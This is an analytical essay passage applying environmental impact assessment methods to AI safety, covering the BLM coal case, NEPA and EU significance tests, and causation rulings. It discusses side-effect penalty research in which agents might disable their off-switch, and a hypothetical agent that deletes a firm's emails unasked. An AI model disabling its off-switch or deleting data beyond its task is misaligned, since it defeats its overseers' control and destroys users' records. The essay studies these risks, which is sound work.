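1. The population and its demand for electricity will grow, and coal will remain the largest source of that electricity.
2. If the BLM refuses the leases, mines elsewhere can supply the missing coal.
3. Power stations will buy and burn as much of the replacement coal as they would have burned from Wyoming.
4. National emissions will therefore be the same with or without the leases.
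5. The effect of the leases on the climate is therefore nil.

Two environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, Judge Briscoe (2017) wrote that the BLM had given no evidence that other mines could easily fill a gap of 230 million tons a year, or do so at a similar price. The agency had not looked at the country's coal reserves, how fast companies could mine them, or the difference in price.

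The weakest premise was that power stations would burn the same amount of coal. The BLM had written that the replacement coal would be "more costly", and it relied on a government energy forecast that contradicted this premise. In one of the forecast's scenarios, the coal price in 2030 was 52% higher and coal consumption was 16% lower, partly because power companies switched to gas, nuclear and renewable energy. The BLM replied that growing demand for electricity would outweigh any price effect, but it had never analysed this. Briscoe called the assumption irrational as well as unsupported, since it contradicted "basic supply and demand principles".

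Growing demand doesn't make the argument valid, because it raises coal use with or without the leases, and the effect of the leases is the difference between those two futures. Other mines would surely have replaced some of the coal, and the court didn't hold otherwise. But even if they had replaced 90% of it, refusing the leases would still have avoided about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

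E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review* described the ruling as the first major decision by a federal appeals court to address perfect substitution directly. Its practical effect was limited because the court ordered the BLM to revise its impact statements but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts. The court also declined to require economic modelling, partly because the groups had not asked for it when they commented on the draft. Since the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies, a similar lawsuit might now fail, even though the economic reasoning would still be wrong.

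### Baselines in AI research

AI researchers faced the same choice when they tried to write a general penalty for side effects, one that would protect the vase in the robot's way without anyone having to list vases. Their agents were small programs that learned by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, usually by moving around a grid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a baseline and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus a weight times that distance.

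Their measure, relative reachability, counts the options that the agent has closed off:

d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state of the world, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(b; x) is how easily the agent could get from b to x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The distance is therefore the average loss of reachability. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for the hundred.

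Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced possible states with possible goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest score the agent could expect on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Scale(s) is the sum of the scores after doing nothing, which keeps the penalty in proportion, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. In the experiments, as few as five random goals produced cautious behaviour, apparently because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

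The vertical bars mean that the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more capable. This is deliberate, because an agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that has been shut down, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

Both papers compare three baselines. One is the starting state, which corresponds to today's conditions. It fails as a baseline when the world changes for reasons other than the agent's actions. In one of the grids designed by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

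The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, much like the no-action alternative. An agent measured against it leaves the sushi alone, but the baseline causes a problem in another grid, where the agent's task is to lift a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so every moment it stays intact counts as a departure.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for the rescue, has ten steps left afterwards, and loses 0.05 points for each step in which the world differs from the inaction baseline. If the rescue keeps the world different for all ten steps, the agent loses 0.5 points over them. The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent loses 0.05 points only once for each action that alters events.

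| What the agent does | Score with inaction baseline | Score with stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the vase break | 0 | 0 |
| Saves the vase and keeps it | 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Saves the vase, then puts it back to break three steps later | 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85 | 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent does best by collecting its reward and then destroying the vase, whereas with stepwise inaction it does best by keeping the vase.

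Stepwise inaction is a shifting baseline, which an ecologist would recognise as a flaw. If the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet. By the time the vase breaks, it is on the belt in the baseline too, so the agent is not penalised for the breakage. Both papers therefore compare the predicted future if the agent takes the action and then stops with the predicted future if it stops now. A version of Turner and colleagues' agent that looked only one step ahead failed a test that required it to leave its off-switch alone.

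These methods belong to an earlier period of AI research. A program can add up every possible state of a small grid, but nobody can list the possible states of a company's mailboxes and code. Developers now test for side effects mainly by counting them, as OpenAI did with Astra in simulated workplaces. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the earlier idea but lets other kinds of score replace the Q-values. It also adjusts λ while the agent works, using a statistical method that limits the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Nobody has to guess λ any more, but somebody still has to choose the "baseline action" against which the method measures every action.

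### Rival models as the baseline

In a system card, the usual baseline is the developer's previous model. Astra looks like an improvement because it did better than Sol on OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks. A firm that has never used an agent would compare Astra with its own employees, but the card does not include their error rate on the same tasks. A better model can also do more total damage if people use it more. At the rates OpenAI measured with the confirmation policy, 1,000 tasks given to Sol would produce 80 unintended outcomes, and 3,000 tasks given to Astra would produce 90.

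Developers can also compare a new model with what their rivals already offer. The danger it adds to what already exists is called marginal risk, and this is often the right thing to measure. Withholding a model protects nobody if it provides only information found in any chemistry textbook. But the claim that a dangerous model adds little risk relies on the same reasoning as the argument about coal. It assumes that a rival's model can do the same harm, that people who could not use the new model would turn to the rival's, and that they would succeed as often. The last two assumptions need evidence. The rival's model may cost more, refuse more requests or take more skill to run, and each obstacle would deter some people, just as more expensive coal would have led some power stations to burn less.

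OpenAI wrote a comparison with rivals into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. OpenAI later said that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

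There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Once a rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, criminals can use that one, so strict limits on a second model prevent much less harm. The limits still have drawbacks, because a security researcher whom the more careful company refuses may switch to the rival, which then gains customers and influence. A written clause with conditions is also better than a company quietly loosening its rules under commercial pressure.

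The main objection is that every developer can use the others' releases to excuse its own. Suppose three companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, and any one model would be enough to cause the full harm. Each company can truthfully say that its model added no harm, given the other two. The three assessments therefore add up to no harm, although the harm would not have happened if none of the companies had released a model. The companies also partly create the baseline themselves, since one may release a model because it expects the others to do so.

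OpenAI's conditions partly address this. The clause applies only after a rival has released a system, whereas the BLM relied on a forecast of what other mines would do. The promise to stay more protective should also keep OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would determine how far the rest could lower theirs. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the adjustment increases overall risk, using a baseline that already includes the rival's model. Against that baseline, even a large cut in safeguards could look small. A developer could guard against this by also reporting the risk compared with a fixed date before any company had released such a model, much as the 1950s survey allows a comparison with the original 3,000 frogs.

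## Deciding which effects are significant

With a baseline, the county's ecologist can predict that the road will reduce the wetland's frog population by a third, but somebody still has to decide whether that loss is significant. Significance combines a prediction (how many frogs will be lost, and for how long) with a value judgement (how much frogs matter in this place), so no instrument measures it.

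A small effect can be significant, though people often confuse significance with size. In 2013 the EU's highest court considered a bypass around Galway, in Ireland, that would have permanently destroyed about 1.5 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat of bare, fissured rock. That was about half of one per cent of the 270 hectares in the protected site. The court held that a lasting loss of such a habitat harms the integrity of the whole site. Natural England, the government's adviser on nature in England, says major damage to protected sites is uncommon and small-scale effects are more common, so its staff often have to judge whether a small loss matters.

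Probability is also separate from significance. If a dam above a town has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting each year, it will probably never burst, but few assessors would call the flood insignificant. *Lessons from an International Initiative to Set and Share Good Practice*, which deals with human health, treats likelihood as part of the prediction and considers acceptability later, since even an unlikely effect may be unacceptable if it is severe enough.

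Public concern alone is a poor guide to which effects are significant. Residents may send 400 letters about traffic noise and none about polluted groundwater they cannot see. But their letters can be evidence of what they value, because an ecologist can count the frogs in a pond without knowing that the local school has used it for 40 years.

### Two uses of one word

At screening, a likely significant effect triggers a full review. A false alarm makes the proponent do an unnecessary study, but a miss means that nobody studies the effect properly, so there is a good case for a low threshold. Later, decision-makers use significance to weigh the findings. Under Canada's federal assessment act of 2012, a finding that a project was likely to cause significant harm sent the case to the cabinet, which had to decide whether the harm was justified. At either stage, a finding of significance takes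 up the proponent's time or puts the project at risk, so the proponent has a reason to want every effect judged insignificant.

Lawmakers can also exempt actions from assessment before anyone considers whether their effects are significant. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) explains that the Senate bill behind the law of December 2026 would narrow the kinds of federal decision that NEPA covers and exclude certain activities, including some infrastructure repairs that cost less than $10 million. A cost limit is easy to check, but it measures only the size of a project. Repairing a weir beside a salmon spawning ground may do more harm than repairing one on a disused canal, even if both repairs cost the same.

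### Context and intensity

NEPA used the word "significantly" from the start without defining it. The best-known definition comes from the 1978 regulations, which the Council on Environmental Quality (2015) kept in force for about four decades. The regulations required officials to consider an effect's context and intensity.

Context means the setting in which the effect matters, such as the locality, the region or the whole country. For a project on a single site, officials would usually look at the local effects. The loss of 300 frogs is significant for one wetland but not for the whole country. Intensity means the severity of the effect, and the regulations listed ten considerations for judging it. The table applies them to the county's road.

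| Consideration | The county's road |
|---|---|
| Effects may be good or bad, and a net benefit does not rule out significance | Faster ambulances do not cancel the loss of frogs |
| Public health or safety | Ambulance times, flooded cellars |
| Unique features of the area, such as wetlands or parkland | The route crosses a wetland |
| Effects that are likely to be highly controversial | Hydrologists dispute the water model |
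| Highly uncertain effects, or unique or unknown risks | Nobody knows how well the culverts will work |
| Precedent for future actions | This could be the first of a dozen wetland roads |
| Links to other actions that are significant in combination | Farm drains upstream |
| Historic sites and scientific or cultural resources | None on the route |
| Endangered or threatened species and their critical habitat | Depends on whether the frog is a listed species |
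| Threatened violation of environmental law | Salty runoff may breach a state water standard |

One consideration was whether a project's effects were controversial. Courts generally read "controversial" as meaning a serious dispute about the size or nature of the effects, so opposition to the project was not enough. Otherwise, any well-organised group could have forced a full study by objecting.

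Two of the other considerations are especially relevant to new technology. Uncertainty counts towards significance, so an agency that knows little about an effect has a reason to study it. The Canadian questionnaire for automated decisions does the opposite by giving unanswered questions the lowest risk score. Precedent also counts, because an agency that has approved one road through a wetland will find it harder to refuse the next.

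The regulations did not assign weights to the ten considerations or set a passing score. Some courts held that a single consideration could be enough to require a full statement, but an official could also write a paragraph on each of the ten and conclude that none mattered much. The Council on Environmental Quality replaced the list with a shorter instruction in 2020 and restored a version of the list in its *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Implementation Rule* (2024). It withdrew that version along with its other regulations in 2025, which left each agency to write its own test.

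### Lists and criteria in Europe

Annex I of the EU's assessment directive lists projects that always need an assessment, often only if they are large enough. Examples are airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres and farms with more than 3,000 places for fattening pigs. For projects listed in Annex II, member states must decide whether an assessment is needed, and they can do so case by case, by setting thresholds, or both.

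For the projects in Annex II, Annex III supplies the criteria, under three headings:

- The project itself: its size, its combination with other projects, its use of natural resources, its waste and pollution, and the risk of accidents.
- The location: how people already use the land, how well its natural resources can recover, and how much disturbance the area can absorb, with special attention to places such as wetlands, coasts and densely populated areas.
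- The potential impact: its extent, intensity, probability, duration, frequency and reversibility, and whether anyone could effectively reduce it.

A list is predictable, and a proponent cannot avoid assessment of a listed project by arguing that it is unnecessary. But a threshold can treat similar projects differently, since a farm with 2,900 pigs may fall below it and one with 3,100 above it, though they pollute almost equally. Ireland once set thresholds for several kinds of project by size alone, and in 1999 the EU's court ruled against it because even a small project can have significant effects in a sensitive place. The county's two-lane road would go to screening, where its location in a wetland would be a strong reason to require an assessment.

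### Scores and grids

Many assessors prefer numbers. In 1971, Luna Leopold and colleagues at the US Geological Survey published an early and influential matrix that lists 100 possible actions, such as blasting or road building, along one side and 88 features of the environment along the other. In each cell where an action could affect a feature, the assessor writes two numbers from 1 to 10, one for the magnitude of the effect and one for its importance. The cell for the embankment and the frogs might contain a 4 and a 7. Because the two numbers are separate, a reader can accept the ecologist's prediction and still dispute the value placed on frogs.

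Later grids usually combine two ratings to decide whether an effect is significant. A common version multiplies the sensitivity of the thing affected by the magnitude of the change. For example, a score of 6 or more might count as significant.

| | Small change (1) | Medium change (2) | Large change (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium sensitivity (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
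| High sensitivity (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose the ecologist rates the frogs as medium in sensitivity. Losing a third of them is then significant if the ecologist calls it a large change, which gives a score of 6, but not if the ecologist calls it a medium change, which gives a score of 4.

The multiplication is also less exact than it looks. A small change to a very sensitive fen scores 3 × 1 = 3, and a medium change to a moderately sensitive meadow scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the effect on the meadow seems more significant. But "low", "medium" and "high" are only ranks, and there is no reason to assume that high is exactly three times low. If the assessor numbers the levels 1, 2 and 5, the fen scores 5 and the meadow still scores 4.

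A grid is useful if it makes the assessor explain each rating, but often it does not. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) describes statements that defined significance by sensitivity and magnitude but did not clearly justify how they had characterised either.

### Reasonable scientific doubt

The Habitats Directive deals with uncertainty much more strictly, as a dispute over cockles showed. In 1999 and 2000 the Dutch government licensed mechanical cockle fishing in the Waddenzee, a protected area for birds. Two conservation groups argued that the fishing permanently damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most of the studies did not clearly show significant harm. If the groups had had to prove damage, the licences would probably have stood.

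The European Court of Justice's *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually known as the *Waddenzee* judgment, set two tests that both resolve doubt in favour of the protected site. An authority must order an assessment unless objective information allows it to rule out a significant effect. After the assessment, it may approve the project only if "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" that the project will not harm the site's integrity. The court left the Dutch authorities to apply these tests to cockle fishing, which it did not ban, and noted that they could still use the directive's exception for overriding public interest.

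The judgment also defined a significant effect on a protected site as one likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives. If the county's wetland were a protected site and its objective were to keep at least 800 breeding frogs, a fall from 900 to 600 would be significant even if the species were common elsewhere. If the site existed only to protect orchids, the loss of the frogs would not be significant unless it affected the orchids.

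*In dubio pro natura* (Van Eeckhoutte, 2024) sums up the approach in its title, which means "when in doubt, for nature". A rule this strict would stop almost all building if it applied everywhere. It is workable partly because it protects a limited set of places, which cover less than a fifth of the EU's land.

### Promises that make an effect insignificant

An American agency can avoid a full impact statement by relying on mitigation. Suppose the Corps finds that the embankment would significantly harm the frogs but that six culverts would keep the pools wet. It can make the culverts a condition of the permit and issue what lawyers call a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact.

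In 1981 the CEQ advised agencies to rely on mitigation for a finding of no significant impact only if a law required the measures or the original proposal included them. By 2011 it accepted such findings more generally, if agencies committed to the measures and monitored them.

Judging the effect after mitigation keeps the forecast to the road the county intends to build, with culverts. The prospect of a shorter review also gives the county a reason to add the culverts early, when they are cheap.

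The argument for judging an effect's significance before accounting for mitigation is that a full review is where someone would check whether measures such as culverts work. An agency that assumes they will work skips the study that could have shown otherwise. The risk grows with the number of measures. If a finding of no significant effect depends on ten independent measures, each with a 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten will work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

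At screening, when authorities decide whether a project needs an assessment, the EU's general assessment directive lets them consider the proponent's planned measures for reducing harm. For protected nature sites, the EU's court ruled in 2018 that authorities may consider such measures only in the assessment itself, not at screening.

The simplest remedy is to report both verdicts, so readers can see how much depends on the promise. OpenAI did something similar when it reported its workplace test results with and without the confirmation policy, which shows customers how much protection they would lose by switching the policy off.

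### How seldom assessors find significance

*The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Murray, Wong and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten recent assessments from British Columbia and found that conclusions of significant harm were "exceedingly rare". Assessors used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10% of the valued components, which are the things an assessment is meant to protect, such as a salmon run.

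In every case where a predicted effect exceeded its threshold, the assessors still called it insignificant. They wrote that the effect covered a small area or a short time, that conditions had already exceeded the limit before the project, or that the model was uncertain, though under the American test of 1978 that uncertainty would have counted towards significance. Sometimes they substituted a laxer threshold.

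Hegmann (2019), in a critique published under the same title, objected that the study gave too little weight to the complexity of assessment. Complexity may well explain why an assessor sometimes sets a threshold aside, but it explains less convincingly why every such decision favoured the project.

Singh and colleagues looked more widely, at 68 impact statements from seven places: British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. They mostly took the ten most recent statements available from each place. The median number of significant effects per statement was two for the project itself and zero for cumulative effects.

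In 19% of the statements, assessors judged the significance of effects both before and after mitigation. These statements contained 447 effects that were significant before mitigation and had a mitigation measure attached. Assessors expected the promised measures to leave only 22 of them significant, a 95% reduction. Singh and colleagues found no statement that documented both how effective its measures would be and how uncertain that was.

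In 69% of the statements, the assessors did not clearly describe their criteria for significance, and in every statement they relied on professional judgement for most or all of their verdicts. Assessors also cannot find an effect significant if it starts after the period they assess. Eight of nine mining statements considered only the short term after closure, although acid water can drain from an old mine for decades or centuries. Consultation directly shaped the verdicts only in New Zealand, where Maori teams identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the effects on them in five of the seven statements.

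Singh and colleagues consider a reasonable defense of the practice, which is that assessment may work mainly by discouraging harmful designs before anyone writes the document. If the county switches from an embankment to a viaduct because it knows the embankment would look bad in the statement, the statement will correctly report little harm to the frogs. The low count would then be a sign of success, and some of the 425 effects that disappeared after mitigation may reflect real improvements to the plans.

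This reply explains a low count better than it explains the Canadian thresholds. Those effects were still above the limit in the plans the proponents submitted, so early redesign had not removed them. The reply is also hard to check, because proponents rarely publish the designs they abandoned.

The two studies share several researchers and both include British Columbia, so they are not fully independent. They counted what assessors wrote and did not measure the projects' actual effects. The evidence fairly strongly supports a suspicion of bias, but it cannot show what share of the effects judged "insignificant" were significant.

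### One deletion under four tests

The furniture maker's agent can be used to compare the methods. Suppose trials suggest that when the mailbox is nearly full, the agent deletes old emails without being asked. At this firm it would do so about four times a year and delete about 300 emails each time. Most are quotations that expired long ago, but a few are the only copies of invoices or of certificates for the firm's timber. The email service keeps deleted messages for 30 days and then erases them. Across the 5,000 firms that later buy the agent, the same rate would mean 20,000 rounds of deletion and six million lost emails a year.

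Under the 1978 test, 1,200 lost emails a year might not justify a long study in the context of one firm, but probably would in the context of 5,000 firms. The case for a study is stronger because the developer does not know what the mailboxes contain, the loss of invoices may break record-keeping laws, and customers who accept this agent may give the next one the same permissions. An official could still decide against a long study, because no rule sets how much weight each point gets.

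**The European lists and criteria.** A regulator could write a list for agents like Annex I, for example by requiring an assessment of any agent that can delete data at more than 1,000 organisations. No such list exists. The AI Act has its own Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, but purchasing is not among them. Under the environmental criteria, the agent would need an assessment because the deletion is frequent, widespread and irreversible after 30 days.

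**The scoring grid.** If the firm holds 400,000 emails, the agent deletes 0.3% of them in a year. An assessor might rate the archive's sensitivity as medium (2) and the change as small (1). The score is then 2 × 1 = 2, below the significance threshold of 6. If the assessor gives invoices their own row, the sensitivity rises to 3, but the score is still only 3. The effect becomes significant only if the assessor decides that losing even a few invoices is at least a medium change (2).

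Under the *Waddenzee* test, the firm first has to say what it is protecting, which might be invoices and timber certificates, with the objective that none is lost before the firm may legally discard it. Nobody can rule out that the agent will delete one too early, so the firm must assess that risk, and it may not switch the agent on while there is reasonable doubt about whether this will happen.

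| Method | Full study? | May the agent go ahead? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 US test | Probably, for 5,000 firms | The decision-maker chooses | Uncertainty, precedent and possible breaches of law |
| EU lists and criteria | Yes | The authority chooses, after considering the findings | Scale and irreversible loss |
| Scoring grid | No | Yes | A tiny share of all emails |
| *Waddenzee* test | Yes | Not until the protected records are safe | Doubt about a few important records |

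The grid and the *Waddenzee* test give different results because the grid rates the average email, while the test concerns the few emails that matter. For deletion, the *Waddenzee* test suits the firm better, since keeping thousands of worthless emails does not make up for losing an invoice.

Test results alone would rarely satisfy the strict test, though. If an agent deletes nothing in 300 trials, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials. At 2,000 tasks a year, a rate of 1% would still mean 20 deletions. Removing the agent's permission to delete, or keeping copies that it cannot reach, would meet the test far more easily. As with nature sites, the strict test makes sense for a short list of protected things, because a firm that applied it to every email could hardly use an agent at all.

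### Who sets the limit

An obvious objection to borrowing these methods is that environmental assessors can often use limits set by somebody else, while AI developers mostly set their own. EU law, for example, limits the yearly average of nitrogen dioxide in the air to 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and the limit falls to 20 in 2030. If a road would raise the level beside a school from 38 to 41, its proponent cannot raise the limit to allow it. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote both the framework that defines "Critical" and the scale from 0 to 4 on which its monitor rated Astra's behaviour.

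Environmental assessors often have no outside limit either, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. For example, no general law limits how many frogs a wetland may lose. Fewer than half the statements in Singh and colleagues' sample used a numerical threshold for any of their effects. An outside limit also doesn't guarantee a sound judgment, as the Canadian cases showed. Air pollution is subject to many official limits, yet *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a study of Indian assessments, rated the judging of significance as the weakest stage overall.

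The objection is right about who makes the final decision. Even where no limit exists for harm to frogs, the Corps has to accept or reject the county's judgment of the effect on them. An AI developer can choose the threshold, run the test, decide whether the model has passed and release it without any authority's agreement. California's act sets an external threshold, but only for catastrophes, so it doesn't cover harms as small as a deleted invoice.

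Some laws not written for AI already set outside standards for deletion. British companies must generally keep their accounting records for six years for tax purposes. EU privacy law treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, which an organisation must normally report within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to put people at risk. These duties apply to a firm's particular records, so the furniture maker can test its agent against them more easily than the developer can.

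The developer could still set a threshold and publish it before testing starts, so that nobody could change it after seeing the results. It might promise no more than one unrequested deletion in 10,000 tasks. By the same rule of thumb, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials with no unrequested deletions, fewer than the 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI used to simulate its employees' work.

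## Indirect effects and where responsibility for them ends

A limit on an AI agent's unrequested deletions covers only what the agent does itself, but harm can also come through decisions people make afterwards. The 1978 US regulations on environmental impact assessment defined indirect effects as those an action causes "later in time or farther removed in distance" that are still reasonably foreseeable, including the growth a project encourages. If a new county road leads builders to put 200 houses beside it, the sewage and paved ground that come with the houses are indirect effects of the road.

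A chain of indirect effects has no natural end. New houses bring children, the children need a school, and the school needs a car park. An assessor has to stop somewhere, and most legal disputes about where to stop involve one or more of three tests.

### Three tests of causation

The but-for test is whether an effect would have happened without the project. Suppose 200 houses are built beside a new road, on fields that drain into a wetland, and builders would have put 150 of them elsewhere in the county if there were no road. The road then adds 50 houses and moves 150. The Bureau of Land Management relied on this test when it argued that other mines would supply the same coal. Used alone, the test includes too much. It would count burglaries of the houses as effects of the road, but few people think a wetland permit calls for a study of burglary.

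An effect counts as foreseeable if a sensible person deciding on the project would expect it. If the county has already zoned nearby fields for housing, for example, that person would expect houses to be built there. An assessor can't foresee which house will have a leaking oil tank, but can still predict the kind of harm and its rough scale.

Under the power test, an effect counts only if the decision-maker could have prevented it, which can be hard to determine. The Army Corps of Engineers can refuse the wetland permit for the road, and without the road there would probably be few houses in those fields, but the Corps has no say over where the county allows housing.

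### Trucks from Mexico

The power test comes from *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen*, a 2004 US Supreme Court case. Since 1982 the United States had kept most Mexican trucks close to the border, under a ban that the President could lift. In 2001 a trade panel found that the ban broke the North American Free Trade Agreement, and President George W. Bush said he intended to end it. Congress then blocked funds for processing Mexican firms' applications until a federal truck safety agency had written new rules for those firms.

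The agency wrote the rules and published an environmental assessment that included the pollution from extra roadside inspections but not the exhaust from the additional trucks. Opponents argued that the trucks could not come until the agency issued its rules, so the exhaust was an effect of the rules.

The Court ruled unanimously for the agency. The exhaust passed the but-for test and was easy to foresee, but Justice Thomas wrote that this was not enough. The law required the agency to register any Mexican carrier that met the safety and insurance requirements, so it could not have kept trucks out to protect the air, whatever a study of the exhaust found. The Court held that an agency is not a legally relevant cause of an effect if it has "no ability to prevent a certain effect" because its legal powers are limited.

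The Court added that NEPA requires a "reasonably close causal relationship" between an action and an effect. It took the phrase from a 1983 case about whether regulators had to study people's fear of another accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The Court compared the requirement to proximate cause, the rule in injury law that cuts off liability for remote consequences.

This makes sense for an agency with no choice, but the President had the power to keep the trucks out, and NEPA does not bind the President. As a result, nobody had to study the exhaust before the border opened.

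An agency's power to prevent an effect can also widen what it must assess. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission should have estimated the emissions from power stations that new gas pipelines would supply, or explained why it could not. The court treated the commission as a legal cause of those emissions because the commission could refuse a pipeline on environmental grounds.

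### An oil railway in Utah

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court narrowed agencies' duty to study indirect effects. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would connect the Uinta Basin, an oil-producing area of Utah, to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved it in 2021 after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The Board studied the line's own effects, such as those on streams and wildlife. It noted that the line would encourage drilling in the basin and refining elsewhere, but did not fully study either. An appeals court overturned the approval, partly for that reason.

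All eight justices who took part agreed that the appeals court was wrong, but they split five to three on why. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the five, gave two main reasons.

One was about scope. NEPA requires an agency to study the project it is reviewing, and the oil wells and refineries were separate projects that the board did not regulate. Even if the board could foresee their effects, the decisions of other companies and regulators broke the chain of legal causation. Kavanaugh wrote that distant effects can still count when they come from the project itself, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downstream, but that a housing development somebody might one day build near a highway does not.

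The other reason was deference. An agency has to choose how far to follow a chain of effects and how much detail to include, and Kavanaugh wrote that judges should accept these choices if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". He complained that courts had lengthened impact statements and slowed projects by demanding more and more analysis. He added that courts need not overturn an approval because of a flaw in the statement unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

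Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, would have decided the case on the narrower ground of *Public Citizen*. A railway generally has to carry any lawful freight its customers bring, and in her view the board could not refuse a line because of what people would do with the freight. The board therefore had no power to act on a study of drilling or refining. She thought the majority had relied unnecessarily on its policy views.

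Under Kavanaugh's reasoning, the 200 houses are a separate project, so the Corps may leave them out of its assessment. Under Sotomayor's, the Corps would have to study them if it could refuse a wetland permit because of them. It probably could, because its rules have long required it to weigh the public interest, including land use.

*Deference Squared* (2025), a Congressional Research Service note for Congress, describes the decision as constraining the analysis of separate but related projects and giving agencies more discretion. It also notes that the Court acknowledged a "gray area" and left agencies to decide how to handle effects removed in time or place. An agency that wants to study the houses can still do so, although under this ruling an opponent will struggle to force it to. Some critics read the decision too broadly. A legal memo by Bookbinder (2026), for example, describes it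 as eliminating a project's "indirect effects" from consideration.

### An oil well in Surrey

A year earlier, the UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). A company wanted to produce oil for 25 years from wells at Horse Hill, near Gatwick Airport. The council's scoping advice had asked for the climate effect of the oil itself, but the company's statement covered only emissions from the site. The council accepted this and approved the project in 2019. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the approval in court.

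The site's emissions came to 140,958 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over the project's life. Burning the oil would emit about 10.6 million tonnes, roughly 75 times as much. The statement therefore covered about 1.3% of the total.

The court ruled for Finch by three votes to two. The law, which the UK had taken from the EU's assessment directive, requires a study of a project's "direct and indirect" effects. Everyone in the case agreed that if the company extracted the oil, somebody would burn it. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, held that this met even the strictest test of causation, since extraction was enough to make the emissions practically certain. The emissions counted even though they would come from cars and aircraft far from Surrey, because carbon dioxide affects the climate wherever people emit it. Refining did not break the chain of causation, since it is just a step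 between extracting crude oil and using it.

Leggatt also rejected the argument that the emissions were outside the company's control. The company could not control how much motorists drove, but it could prevent the emissions by leaving the oil in the ground.

The Court of Appeal had treated the link between extraction and burning as a matter for the council's judgment. Leggatt held that the council's decision could not be upheld on that basis either, because two councils could then look at identical wells and reach opposite conclusions about what the law required.

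In dissent, Lord Sales argued that the directive did not cover emissions from the later use of a project's product. He thought those emissions were a matter for national energy policy, which a local council was badly placed to judge.

| Point | Utah railway | Surrey oil well |
|---|---|---|
| Would people burn the oil without the project? | Some of it, because trucks already carried oil out of the basin | Not this oil |
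| Were the emissions foreseeable? | Yes, in general | Yes, and easy to calculate |
| Could the authority refuse the project because of them? | No, according to the concurrence | Yes |
| Who decides how far to follow the chain? | Mostly the agency | The court, as a question of law |
| Did the assessment have to cover them? | No | Yes |

The power test explains much of the contrast, because Surrey could have refused permission on climate grounds. But it doesn't reconcile Leggatt's reasoning with Kavanaugh's, because Kavanaugh would probably have treated the refineries as separate projects even if the American board had been free to reject the railway.

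The British ruling soon affected larger projects. In September 2024 the High Court cancelled permission for a coal mine in Cumbria, and in January 2025 a Scottish court found the approvals of the Rosebank and Jackdaw offshore fields unlawful because nobody had assessed the emissions from burning their oil and gas. The government held back decisions on offshore fields while it wrote guidance on how companies should estimate these emissions and judge their effect on the climate. The guidance, published in June 2025, does not require ministers to refuse a field with large emissions.

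### The American law of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which rewrites large parts of NEPA. Congress passed a revised version of the bill that four senators introduced on 30 September, but most published commentary describes the original. The Senate approved the revision by 62 to 33, and the House accepted it unchanged by 249 to 176, according to Joule Post.

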